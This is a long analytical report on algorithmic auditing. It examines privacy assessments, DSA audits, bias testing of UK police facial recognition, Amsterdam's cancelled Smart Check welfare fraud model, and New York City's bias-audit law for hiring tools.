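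In a similar case, PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook's privacy programme for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that the controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data without their permission. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC privacy charges.

The assessors' fees may have contributed to both clean results, but the task was also weak. Assessors asked whether a company had reasonable controls and was following them, and they often relied on what managers told them. An honest assessor could answer yes even if the company was breaking a promise to its users.

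The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook dealt with both problems. Facebook still paid the assessor, but the order gave the agency power to approve and remove the assessor, and it required the assessor to gather evidence independently instead of relying primarily on management's assertions.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms choose and pay the auditors who conduct their yearly audits, but the fee cannot depend on the result. An auditor cannot sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules guard against crude bribery and some conflicts of interest, but auditors still have a reason to please the platform, because it can keep hiring them for up to ten years.

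Several of the first audit reports, which platforms published in late 2024, nevertheless contained negative overall opinions on the companies that paid for them. This is evidence that auditors don't always protect whoever pays them. It is weaker evidence that they are strict, because under the European Commission's rules a negative conclusion on a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor can fail a platform over a minor reporting duty and still accept the platform's account of the risks it poses to children or elections.

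In Gujarat, the researchers could calculate how often auditors wrongly passed a plant because other people had remeasured a random sample. The closest European equivalent is enforcement by the Commission. In December 2025, two years after opening its investigation, it fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. Such decisions can reveal that a particular audit was too generous, but not how often this happens, because the Commission investigates platforms it already suspects rather than a random sample.

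## Police facial recognition: accuracy tests of a system whose use is disputed

People who oppose police facial recognition regardless of how well it works may see a good test result as harmful, because it makes the technology easier to defend. Britain is a useful case for judging that claim because its national measurement laboratory has tested the software that police use, and its equality regulator has called the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful. However, the audit that drew wide attention to such tests was American, and the software it covered performed badly.

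### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose program was Face++, sold them. The researchers had no contract with these companies, so this was a third-party audit.

Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so a program could do badly on darker faces and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and sorted the faces by sex and a dermatologists' skin-type scale. Each program they tested classified between 88% and 94% of the faces correctly, but all did worst on darker-skinned women.

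*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the companies' updated programs and on two others, from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates.

| Program | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
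| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, which Raji and Buolamwini took as evidence that public naming works. The poor results for Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, support the same conclusion, but nobody had tested those two programs earlier, so they may have been improving too. The named companies also knew what sort of photographs to prepare for.

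Guessing a person's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name, which is what the police want to do, and a program can be good at one but bad at the other. Even so, the audit established a kind of test that people soon applied to police software, and it established training on more varied faces as the remedy.

### The objection to equal accuracy

Nabil Hassein's *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) had already opposed making the software better at recognising Black faces. Hassein accepted that it often failed to detect them because programmers had trained it on unrepresentative data. But he argued that if the police already watch and arrest Black people disproportionately, more accurate software will help them do more of it. He saw a temporary advantage in the failures, which he described as "partially obscuring ourselves from the eyes of the white supremacist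 state".

An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, applies the same objection to how developers obtain more varied faces. It describes people collecting facial scans from homeless Black people in Los Angeles and Atlanta for five-dollar Starbucks gift cards. The essay borrows the historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term "predatory inclusion" for programmes that include marginalised people but leave them worse off.

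Hassein's argument applies much better to missed matches than to false ones. When the software misses a face, the person walks on unrecognised. When it matches a face to the wrong name, the police may stop an innocent person, and even someone who opposes the whole system has a reason to want fewer of those stops. If 100 Black people on a police watchlist pass a camera and better software recognises 90 of them instead of 70, the police stop 20 more people. Whether that is a gain depends on who is on the list and why, which an accuracy test cannot establish. Better software usually makes fewer errors of both kinds, so someone who wants only fewer false matches will usually get fewer missed matches too.

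### The legitimation argument

The wider claim, that auditing a disputed system makes it more acceptable, has four steps:

1. Auditors test one property of the system, such as whether it makes errors equally often for different groups.
2. The system passes.
3. Officials, buyers or the public treat the pass as approval of the system as a whole.
4. They stop asking whether anyone should use it.

In 2023 the AI Now Institute argued for the last step in detail. It argued that audits are procedural. A company documents, tests and discloses, and can treat the expense as a cost of doing business, whereas a bright-line rule would forbid certain uses. Microsoft, Google and other large companies had developed their own auditing tools, which the institute took as a sign that they found audits easier to accept than such rules. It quoted the researchers Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who complained that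 work on algorithmic fairness can keep people from asking, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

The institute was skeptical of proposals to involve affected communities in audits, predicting that companies would gain legitimacy from the consultation while the people they had harmed did the work. It saw more value in inspections where a regulator checks for breaches of a clear standard, such as the British data regulator's investigation of Clearview AI, which sells searches of a facial recognition database.

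This is a good account of why companies might prefer audits, but it includes little evidence that audits displaced anything. Legislators who vote for an audit requirement might never have voted for a ban. The argument also depends on the system passing its audit, and many do not. Buolamwini and Gebru published audit results for systems that did poorly, and Amsterdam cancelled a welfare fraud model after testing it.

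### Whether a pass raises trust

Several experiments are relevant to whether passing a test leads people to approve of an AI system in general. They study certification labels, which tell ordinary people that somebody has audited a system and found it trustworthy.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Participants rated their trust in an imagined AI system from 0 to 100, then learned about a label and rated the same system again as if it carried that label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses such as hiring and medical diagnosis, and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes uses such as route planning. Because the same people gave both ratings, they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 francs towards the survey but had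 no part in the design or analysis.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the before-and-after problem by showing different people different versions. They ran three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. In the largest, people rated a labelled system's competence and reliability at 5.06 out of 7 on average, against 4.27 for the same system without a label. Their intention to use it was also higher, at 4.04 against 3.40. The effect was much the same for hiring as for music recommendations. But the researchers told people in the comparison group that the system "has not received a certification label", so part of the gap may come from distrust of a system that seemed to lack something.

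Not every experiment finds that certification raises trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally left trust unchanged, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), which reviews these conflicting results, repeats one explanation, that a label helps most when a system already seems moderately trustworthy. In a 2026 experiment with 644 participants, summarised in OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, certification raised trust and lowered vigilance at first, but the effect diminished once people had used the system. People who only walk past a police camera don't use the system themselves, so they have no such chance to revise their opinion.

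A label can raise trust moderately, but it doesn't always. This is not enough to support the legitimation argument, because the labels in these experiments described a system as trustworthy in general, so people who trusted the system more were not misreading them. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to show people a narrow result, such as equal error rates, and ask whether it changed their views on police use of the system. It would also help to ask officials, since they make the decision.

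Scharowski and colleagues' interviews with 12 people are more relevant. Only two of the 12 said the label's "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected from its name. Some feared that a label could encourage "blind trust". They also noticed that the label included no ethical reasoning for approving the use of AI in a particular setting in the first place.

### The 2023 test of live facial recognition

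In live facial recognition, a camera scans the faces of people walking by. Software compares each face with those on a watchlist and scores how similar they are. If a score exceeds a chosen threshold, the software alerts an officer. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people on the list.

British police had a legal reason to test facial recognition software for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, in part because the force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex. The court also held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. An accuracy test could help address the failure to check for bias, but it would not limit officers' discretion.

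The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the UK's measurement standards, carried out the test for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported the results for an algorithm made by the Japanese company NEC. About 400 volunteers walked past cameras roughly ten times each, among crowds totalling more than 130,000 people in London and Cardiff.

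Counter Terror Business's *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met* reports that, with the threshold at 0.6, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89% of the time and wrongly flagged 0.017% of passers-by, or about one in 6,000.

Suppose that 60,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. At those rates, the software correctly flags about 18 people and wrongly flags about ten, so more than a third of its alerts are wrong. If only five people on the list pass by, most of the alerts are wrong. The software is equally accurate in both cases. The share of wrong alerts changes with the number of wanted people in the crowd, which depends on where the police park the van.

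The finding on bias also depended on the threshold. At 0.6 and above, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups or between the sexes. At lower thresholds, false matches disproportionately affected Black people. The algorithm's pass therefore applied only if the police kept the threshold at 0.6 or above.

### What the police made of the result

The police science website Science & Technology in Policing reported that live facial recognition has settings at which the differences between groups are not significant. Its account of retrospective facial recognition, in which police compare an image such as a CCTV still with a database of custody photographs, was less careful. It reported "no demographic performance variation" without mentioning settings.

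By August 2025, the Metropolitan Police were citing the study as evidence that their live facial recognition system was free of bias, and they planned to use it on the approaches to the Notting Hill carnival. The academic who had led an independent review of the force's earlier trials did not think the study could support that claim, according to Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*. Everyone the software had wrongly flagged was from an ethnic minority.

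He had a point about the statistics. False matches are so rare at a high threshold that a test needs many passes to compare groups. If members of one group pass a camera 1,000 times without a false match, the group's true false match rate could still be as high as three in 1,000. Repeat passes by the same volunteer add less information than passes by new people, because a face that resembles someone on the watchlist will probably resemble that person every time. A difference between groups that is not statistically significant in a test of this size may still be real.

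So the police did overstate the result, as the legitimation argument predicts. But they turned "no significant difference at this setting" into "no bias", which is still a claim about accuracy and not about whether police should scan crowds at all. The Court of Appeal's ruling supports the argument better, because it made evidence about bias part of what a force needs to use the technology lawfully. Similarly, courts have relied on a validation standard when admitting the results of forensic DNA software.

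### A bad result for the national database

The Police National Database, which forces across Britain use for retrospective searches, ran on different software, made by the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it for the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing. Some searches used photographs of people who were not in the test database, so any match was an error. In these searches, at one setting, the software returned a wrong match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

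The finding reported in 2023 that retrospective searches showed no variation between groups was for NEC's algorithm. The national system used Cognitec's, which performed quite differently, so the finding would have badly misled anyone who applied it to that system.

DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the data regulator had not known about the problem and had asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity". The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design".

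This episode suggests that official testing is more than a formality. The laboratory worked for the department that ran the database and still reported a large bias. The Home Office then published the findings.

The same documents nevertheless show that the tests had little to do with the decision to use the technology, and none of the stated purposes of testing includes deciding against it. According to the Home Office, ministers in the previous government commissioned the Cognitec test in winter 2023 "alongside work to significantly increase facial recognition (FR) searching", so they were expanding the searches before they knew how the algorithm would perform. The test was meant to help the police configure the technology for "effective and fair deployment". The national database will move to an algorithm from the French company Idemia, which the laboratory has also tested. The Home Office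 plans to use those findings for settings, operator training and the rollout of the new service.

On this evidence, the accuracy tests did not displace the question of whether police should use facial recognition, because ministers had already decided it. Others kept raising it. The equality regulator challenged the Metropolitan Police in 2025, and that December the Home Office opened a public consultation on a legal framework for police facial recognition.

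In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reported on another live system, Apollo 4, made by the Israeli company Corsight. The laboratory used the images collected in 2022 for the NEC study, as it had for Cognitec and Idemia. Using the same images makes the algorithms easier to compare, but any shortage of volunteers from a particular group affects all the results.

### An audit of the police's conduct

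*A Sociotechnical Audit* (2023), by Evani Radiya-Dixit and Gina Neff, covers much of what the laboratory left out. Radiya-Dixit and Neff drew up legal and ethical standards for police use of facial recognition in England and Wales, including whether a force complied with human rights law and whether it had consulted the communities affected. They tested three deployments by British forces against these standards, and all three failed.

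An auditor can therefore examine more than accuracy, and the failures show that widening the audit changes the verdict. The NEC algorithm could pass the laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.6 while the police force using it fell short on consultation or legal safeguards.

A wider audit also has a weakness. Several of the standards concern procedure, so a police force could meet more of them by publishing better documents and holding more meetings. A force that met them all could advertise a much more impressive pass than equal error rates, but that would not satisfy people who want a ban. Radiya-Dixit's 2022 report on the same audit supported a ban on police facial recognition in public places.

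### Moratoria and bans

Defenders of audits can point to the restrictions on facial recognition that followed *Gender Shades* in the United States. San Francisco banned city agencies from using the technology in 2019, and Boston did the same in 2020. In June 2020, IBM left the general facial recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until Congress regulated it. Even the AI Now Institute describes third-party audits such as *Gender Shades* as "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy".

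It is hard to say how much credit the audits deserve. The companies made their announcements within weeks of the murder of George Floyd, during nationwide protests against police violence, and more than two years after *Gender Shades* appeared. The audits had given campaigners figures to cite, but the protests probably explain the timing.

Microsoft's decision still counts against the legitimation argument, because an improved score did not end the dispute over use. By the time of the follow-up audit, its program misclassified only 1.5% of darker-skinned women, so the company had a good result to show police buyers. It ruled out sales to police anyway until there was a federal law.

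Accuracy testing helped to end a ban on police facial recognition in Virginia. In 2021 the state barred local police from using the technology unless the legislature specifically authorised it. In 2022 the legislature let them use it again, provided the algorithm had scored at least 98% for true positives, with minimal variation between demographic groups, in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. One of the campaigners' most persuasive objections had been that the technology was inaccurate, which better software could fix.

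## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: fairness testing that ended in cancellation

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam's welfare department built a model called Smart Check to choose which benefit applications to investigate, tested it repeatedly for bias and then abandoned it. The city had reason to be careful because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

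Journalists from the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the full story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the methods. The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for city staff to run and had to trust the totals the staff returned. The city could not reproduce all of its own earlier figures, but Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

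### What the model was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. The investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, reduce the number of investigations and increase the share that found real errors. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

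The model scored each applicant using 15 pieces of information, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It labelled applicants who scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy". The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it produced its scores.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned which applications city staff had considered worth investigating rather than who commits fraud. The city admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation as a label. More than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients.

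Smart Check could not refuse anyone benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, one investigator would check whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third official would decide. The harm from a wrong flag was therefore mainly the investigation itself and any delay in payments it might cause.

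### The choice of a fairness measure

The city based its fairness measure on that harm. For each group, it divided the number of people wrongly flagged by the total number of people in the group, and it called the model fair if this false positive share was equal across groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
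|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. The measures give conflicting results because a larger share of non-Dutch applicants counted as worth investigating. The figures imply about 60%, compared with about 47% of Dutch applicants, though past caseworkers' prejudices may account for some of that difference.

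The city's measure is easy to defend but does not protect innocent applicants equally. Suppose the false positive share were exactly 15% in both groups. Out of 100 Dutch applicants, about 53 did not merit investigation, and the model would flag 15 of them, or 28%. Out of 100 non-Dutch applicants, only about 40 did not merit it, and the model would again flag 15, or 37%. As long as the groups differ in this way and the model wrongly flags some people, nobody can equalise both the share of all applicants wrongly flagged and the share of innocent applicants flagged, so someone has to make a political choice between them.

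### Two tests and a pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

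The developers then reweighted the training data. Among the cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so traits common among non-Western applicants became less useful to the model as warning signs.

Reweighting worked by the city's measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that reweighting widened this gap. Reweighting also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

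In mid-2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The register dates the pilot to April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August. Bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

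Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to the cut-off of 0.56, which was too low because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The error counts may also be unreliable, because the city's own investigators decided which flags were mistakes. If they were more likely to find fault with migrants' applications, fewer of the flags against migrants would have counted as wrong.

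### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

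The city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the pilot "yielded positive results based on the chosen evaluation metrics" and that the project ended because of the city council's concerns. The journalists' figures and Groot Wassink's own explanation make the claim of positive results hard to accept, but they are compatible with the stated reason for ending the project. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions mounting political pressure and dates the final shelving of the project to autumn 2024.

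The register entry is worse, because it still gives the results from before the pilot. The city last changed it in September 2025 and marks the model as out of use, but still claims there that Smart Check treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and picks out cases better than staff do. This is probably neglect rather than audit-washing, since the city has nothing left to promote, but anyone who relied on the entry would think the model had worked.

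After the cancellation, caseworkers went back to screening applications themselves, a process the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### The objection from welfare recipients

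While building Smart Check, the city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, which it paid €35,000. All three approved, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not.

City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, the developers had cut the number of variables and dropped age, but the council still opposed the plan. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It added that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

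The fundamental-rights objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. The argument from proportion depends on how common fraud is, so it would not apply everywhere, and the city could answer that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes that might leave people in debt. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, gave possible discrimination as another reason for opposing the pilot, and a test can address that concern.

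The city followed the council's advice on how to build the model but ignored its advice against building it. Two months after the letter, the developers ran their first bias test. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, from the city's Openresearch.amsterdam, later used Smart Check as an example of participation and credited the council with "valuable input", but did not mention that the council had asked the city to stop.

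Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also opposed the project outright. He warned that correcting for nationality could leave the model unfair to, for example, migrant women in particular postcodes, without anyone noticing. He had a deeper doubt about whether a government should be allowed to use data on people's past to judge behaviour it cannot predict. He said the city had used everything in "the responsible-AI tool kit" on a fundamentally bad idea.

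De Koning's account of the reweighted model lends some support to the argument that audits legitimise disputed systems. "Because it was fair … we could continue the process," he told the journalists. By then the recipients' objection was more than a year old, and a good score on one measure did not address it.

### The case against predictive decisions

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, make a general argument against systems of this kind. They define predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then decide about that person on the strength of the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight closely, HireVue's software among them. They identify seven flaws that they think developers cannot engineer away:

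1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student who is likely to drop out because of a planned move will not benefit from tutoring.
2. Developers predict a proxy, such as arrests, because they cannot observe what they care about, such as crime.
3. The people in the training data differ from the people the system will judge.
4. Many events in people's lives are not accurately predictable by any method.
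5. When groups differ in their underlying rates, adjusting the algorithm cannot remove every disparity between them.
6. A proper appeals process costs much of the money that automation was supposed to save.
7. People change their behaviour to suit the score.

They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" and that developers should have to justify a system before using it. At present, critics have to prove harm after a system is in use.

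Smart Check fits Wang and colleagues' definition only loosely, because it learned from officials' past judgements and assessed applications that had already been submitted. They treat the automation of human judgement as a separate category. Smart Check still had several of the flaws they describe. Its developers used "investigation-worthy" as a proxy for error, trained the model on a very different population, and reduced one disparity while widening others. The appeals problem was milder, because staff could inspect the reasons for the model's output and a person made each decision.

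Wang and colleagues argue that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their developers promise, and they set aside objections to the institutions that use them. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they replace the phrase about illegitimacy with the claim that the concerns cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms". A developer could in principle rebut that claim with good enough evidence, so the argument creates more work for auditors. The Participation Council's position is easy to confuse with this one, but the Council wanted the project to end before the evidence came in.

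They also hold that a system which imposes a burden needs more justification than one which offers an opportunity. De Zwart seems to agree, since he suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. That too would make predictions about individuals from their data, so he objects mainly to treating people as suspects. A Dutch state commission has drawn a similar line. Its *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026) expresses great concern about data-driven government profiling but accepts the analysis of personal data to reduce inequality, provided that people consent and help shape the policy.

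### What made stopping possible

Smart Check is good evidence against the view that fairness testing is only for show. The city looked for bias, found it and gave up a project that had cost about €500,000, not counting Deloitte's fee. But the city stopped because the model was biased and no better than its staff. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept the model despite the recipients' objection, as it had after the reweighting. In October 2023, weeks before the cancellation, the municipal government wrote that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, complained that the city had never decided which kinds of profiling it considered justified.

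The pilot probably mattered most, since the reweighted model had already passed a bias test on past data. The bias test at pymetrics also relied on past data, and researchers found disparities among real applicants only years later. Amsterdam checked its live results within months, before committing to the system.

The team had also accepted in advance that the model might fail, and knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. De Koning described the approach as seeing whether it "was going to work". But the city had not set an exact standard. In the register entry, it promised only to determine after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, which left room for the argument over another 12 months.

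Both money and politics favored cancellation. City staff had built the model, so no vendor had a product to defend or a contract to enforce, and caseworkers could resume the screening at once. The register entry and the city's openness with journalists meant a bad result would probably become public, and after the childcare scandal the elected council was ready to punish one. The council had little say before that. Its members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

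One case cannot show which of these conditions were necessary. But the bias could easily have gone unnoticed if Amsterdam had not looked for it. Rotterdam, which had a similar model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. In 2023 its journalists reported that Rotterdam's model was biased against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers.

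## New York City's hiring law: compulsory bias audits

Amsterdam chose to test its welfare model for bias and Rotterdam never did, but New York City requires bias audits of certain automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. After the dispute over HireVue's publicity, the chief strategist of HireVue's auditor had blamed the lack of legal requirements. New York's experience is the best evidence so far of what such requirements achieve.

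### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, completed the rules in April 2023. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer or employment agency must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

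The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor does not have to cover age or disability, or check whether the tool predicts job performance.

If a tool gives applicants scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. This comparison can miss a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 48/52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 top scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6/14, or 0.43, though the published ratio would still be 0.92.

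The law sets no minimum score for a tool. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that an employer whose tool does badly has no duty under this law to repair it or stop using it. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published figure might help someone bring a case under them. The law's sponsors relied mainly on publicity, expecting that employers would want to avoid embarrassing results and that applicants could avoid employers who published them. Applicants have no right to have a person assess them instead, unless another law, such as one on disability, gives them one.

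The law binds employers but not the vendors who build and license most of these tools. The city has authority over employers within its borders, but many vendors are based elsewhere. So the employer responsible for the audit often does not hold the data the auditor needs.

### "Substantially assist or replace"

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions about hiring and promotion. Under the department's rules, a tool meets this definition if the employer does one of three things:

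- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

Whether the law covers a tool depends on the employer's procedures, so the same software can be covered at one company and exempt at another. If an employer gives a test score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and CVs and references 30% each, the law covers the test. If it changes the weights to 35% for the score, 35% for the CV and 30% for references, the law no longer covers the test, provided that the score never overrules the other evidence. Mostly the same people would probably get the jobs. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's view that it is exempt.

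Critics had predicted this. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 public comments the department received on its final draft in January 2023. Civil society groups frequently asked it to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the department did. People who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Some of the researchers had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral.

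### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked, as a job seeker might, for the bias audits and applicant notices that the law requires. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Most of the sampled employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for restaurants or warehouses.

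The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an outsider cannot tell why no audit was found on an employer's website, and only some of the possible reasons are violations. The employer may not use an automated tool at all, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit somewhere obscure, or commissioned one and kept the results private.

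Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," meaning that the public has no evidence that an employer has complied but cannot treat that lack of evidence as a violation. Researchers can count the employers that have published audits but cannot calculate what share of covered employers comply, because nobody knows how many are covered.

The consumer organisation Consumer Reports wrote to employers to check the findings. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs, to comply with the law. People who think employers should not use these tools at all would prefer that outcome to any audit result. It suggests that a compulsory audit can discourage the use of a disputed system as well as legitimise it, though one company's reply is weak evidence.

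The published results were nearly all favourable. The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, some of them duplicates of a vendor's. These contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Employers with bad results may have chosen not to publish them. Wright and colleagues had reason to suspect this but could not prove it. Auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the threshold, and several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and later removed it.

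The law gives employers a motive not to publish a bias audit. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The law does not make clear whether each tool, job advertisement or applicant counts as a separate violation, so the maximum could be far higher. But a federal discrimination case could also cost much more, and the published audit would be evidence in it, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client to risk the city's fine.

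Even the published audits were of little use to applicants. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. The rest included diversity statements, privacy notices and financial reports. One employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer explaining why it believed the law did not cover its tool.

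### The auditors' accounts

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's purpose but thought the law was ineffective. One called it "the first pancake", meaning a first attempt that comes out badly but has to be made.

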